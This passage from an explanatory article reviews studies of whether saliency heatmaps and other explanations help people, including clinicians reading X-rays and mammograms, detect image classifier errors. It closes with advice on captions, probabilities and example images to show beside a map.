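For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues used 150 pictures that the network got right, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 that they had altered to mislead it. Across all three kinds, people who saw only the network's confidence judged 72.4% of the ImageNet labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 76.1% for those who saw nearest neighbours. For dog breeds, the figures were 61.7% with confidence only, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 57.2% with nearest neighbours.

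The results for unaltered pictures are more useful here, because they separate right labels from wrong ones:

| Display | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
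| Eye-catching object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

There was no sign that Grad-CAM helped people catch errors in either dataset. The drop of about two points on dogs could easily be chance, since each figure is based on roughly 300 answers.

In the same table, people without a map accepted 75.1% of the right dog labels and 58.3% of the wrong ones, a gap of 16.8 points. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 77.9% and 60.5%, a gap of 17.3 points. Grad-CAM may have made people a little more willing to accept labels, but it made them hardly any better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Extremal Perturbation did worse, narrowing the gap to 11.5 points because people accepted many more of the wrong labels.

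In the study's most favourable result, Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on ImageNet as it really is, where most of the network's labels are right. The estimates were 84.8% for people shown only the network's confidence and up to 88.8% for people also shown a heatmap. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence would get 80.8%. But for Grad-CAM, the gain came from accepting right answers. When the network was right and confident, people agreed with it 98.0% of the time with the map and 92.2% without it. That may be useful to someone who uses a classifier mainly to save time, but it doesn't help someone who is there to catch its mistakes.

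For dogs, the heatmap and confidence-only groups all scored below the program's 81.1% by the same kind of estimate. Most participants weren't dog experts, and Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a distinguishing feature. The misclassified husky is one example. People did worst on dogs that the network had mislabelled with high confidence, catching 25.9% of these errors without a heatmap and 19.6% with Grad-CAM.

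Nearest neighbours helped on ImageNet because they could show features that the image lacked. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters don't, and a reader who sees three lorikeets can check whether the image has it too. With dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost the same as the true one, so they made the wrong label more convincing.

People who saw the map of the eye-catching object caught the most errors on dogs, even though the map had nothing to do with the classifier. They also rejected more labels of every kind. Nguyen and colleagues think people became suspicious because these maps were poor. If so, a bad map can make people look vigilant even though it gives them no information about the network.

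They also checked whether people did better when the map overlapped the annotated object more closely. Among correctly classified pictures, the correlation was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other comparisons. The overlap scores used earlier to find puzzling errors therefore poorly predict whether a map will help people.

Even machine learning experts seemed to do worse with heatmaps than with nearest neighbours. Five researchers who knew Grad-CAM well judged 68.0% of ImageNet labels correctly with it, while six others judged 76.7% correctly with nearest neighbours. Eleven people are too few to establish how large the difference is.

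### Predicting what the network will do

Somebody who understands a classifier should be able to predict its mistakes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people and a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 new pictures, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. They could study 12 similar pictures and the network's answers to them: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

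People with heatmaps predicted the network's response correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them and 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps helped people name features that the network was sensitive to. In one picture without a train, the areas that the map marked as supporting "train" looked like rails. A reader could learn something about the network from that error, but would still have trouble predicting its response to the next picture of a railway. Structured attention graphs gave a much larger advantage over Grad-CAM in the study described earlier.

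*HIVE* (Kim et al., 2022) compared several kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. It reports that explanations led people to trust wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that people had trouble using the explanations to tell the two apart. This fits the dog-breed results, where people accepted more than half of the wrong labels whichever display they saw.

### Clinicians who get wrong advice

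The closest test of a good explanation beside a wrong answer is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students checked an AI's suggestions on chest X-rays. They had training in reading X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 cases: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right in 70% of the cases.

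Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. This rating is separate from whether the AI's suggestion was right, so there are four combinations:

| | Explanation rated poorly | Explanation rated well |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Suggestion right | Confusing | Convincing |

In the misleading cases, as with the malamute, the AI was wrong but its explanations looked right. In one of them, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its well-rated explanations led participants to agree. In a revealing case, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped people notice the error.

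Kayser and colleagues found that when the quality of the map didn't match that of the suggestion, people were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than with no explanation. That figure combines good maps beside wrong suggestions with poor maps beside correct ones. But they also found that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell as the rating of the explanation rose, and this trend was stronger for maps than for text alone.

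A heatmap that marks the right anatomy helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong. Making maps look better on every case, including the ones the AI gets wrong, would make the remaining errors harder to notice. A map whose quality falls when the answer is wrong would help, but Chapagai and colleagues found hardly any link between map quality and correctness in their networks.

Written explanations misled people even more. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its written explanation was rated highly, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when it gave no explanation. They still liked the text best and the maps least. They also thought the model was less accurate when it showed maps, although all the suggestions came from the same classifier. Text and map together gave the best results when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. These findings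 are relevant to vision-language models, which usually answer in fluent prose.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested maps that should have been easier to distrust. In a randomised study, 457 hospital clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations drawn on the X-ray.

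| AI shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Accuracy was 73.0% without AI and lower with the biased model. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of that loss, but the gain was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or a small harm.

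These maps did not look right. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with explanations that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician who knew what to look for could see a reason to doubt the answer. Since these maps gave so little protection, maps that highlight the right place would probably give no more, although Jabbour and colleagues didn't compare the two.

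The wrong label itself is part of what misleads people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the readers reason to trust the system. A heatmap would have to counter the label's influence, but one that marks the right place adds to it.

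Radiologists can't assume that a heatmap marks a finding accurately. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta and colleagues, compared heatmaps with regions marked by human experts. The study covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the human readers on findings that were small or complicated in shape. It located findings better when the model was more confident.

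Chapagai and colleagues tested their own networks on 520 findings from the same benchmark. The brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked finding in 57.5% of cases, and the figure for their transformer was 38.1%. A point chosen by a radiologist fell inside the finding in 88.8% of cases. So maps often miss the finding, and whether a map hits or misses it isn't strong evidence of whether the answer is correct.

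### Errors that heatmaps do expose

Heatmaps work much better when the cause of the error lies outside the object. The 2016 study that introduced LIME tested this with the classifier that labelled any animal on snow a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and then answered again after seeing the explanations:

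| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect on the judgement that mattered, which was whether to use the classifier at all. But the test was easy. The researchers had deliberately built in the fault, there were only two classes, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any map. No comparison group judged the classifier a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice. Alqaraawi and colleagues also question whether the result would hold for a network with many classes.

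Still, a reader needs no special knowledge to object when a heatmap marks the snow in red and the label is "wolf". The study would probably have had different results if the classifier had relied on the colour of the animal's eyes.

Maps can also give some warning of a missed finding. Among findings that Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network did not report, the maps were more focused on the chest for those it had missed than for those that were absent. This held in about 78% of random pairs of one missed and one absent finding in Hanoi, and in about 65% at the training hospital. They interpret such misses as near misses, where strong evidence fell just short of the threshold. This supports drawing maps for classes the network did not predict. But the network's score, which shows how far a finding is from the threshold, was a better warning at every site.

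Some clinical results look more favourable. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen the images once, which alone could have made them faster and more accurate. The comparison would be much stronger if half of the images had come with heatmaps at the first reading. The maps also matched the marked tumours unusually well, with an average IoU of 0.72, so the radiologists saw few bad ones.

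### What to show beside the map

A heatmap needs a caption that names its target class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that different maps of the same picture answer different questions, and that users may misread a map that answers a question they didn't ask. "Areas that raised the malamute score" is a better caption than "why the model chose malamute", because the same areas may have raised the husky score too. A contrastive map should name both classes and show which colour favours each.

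The probabilities of the leading classes belong next to the map. With the numbers invented at the start, the display for the husky could read:

The classifier scored the image as 52% malamute, 35% Siberian husky and 13% Eskimo dog. The red areas of the heatmap raised the malamute score, but other breeds may share the features in those areas. The heatmap does not show whether the answer is right.

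The first line is the most useful because it shows that the classifier nearly gave another answer. In the X-ray study, however, confidence only modestly helped identify errors. When a correct positive finding was paired at random with a false alarm, the classifier was more confident in the correct finding in 61% to 69% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A classifier's probabilities need to be checked wherever it is used. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from the training hospital to Stanford without changing its thresholds, the proportion of patients with fluid in the lungs whom it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still ranked patients reasonably well, so the problem was the threshold. A display could therefore also show how often answers with similar confidence have been right locally, if someone has collected enough cases with reliable labels.

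Example pictures are worth adding, and they should come from the runner-up class as well as the predicted class. Three malamutes that resemble the dog will make "malamute" look plausible, but three huskies chosen in the same way would let the reader compare the breeds. Nguyen and colleagues showed neighbours only from the predicted class, so we don't know whether adding the runner-up would have helped with dog breeds. If someone has tested the picture by covering or replacing the marked area, the display should also give the result, such as "covering the face changes the answer to husky".

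The order also matters, because a reader who answers before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A hospital could do this for a few weeks with heatmaps switched on for a random half of the cases. If clinicians correct no more mistakes with the maps than without them, or change more right answers to wrong ones, the evidence above gives little reason to keep the maps on the screen. For a pet owner who wants to know a dog's breed, the two names and their probabilities are probably enough.
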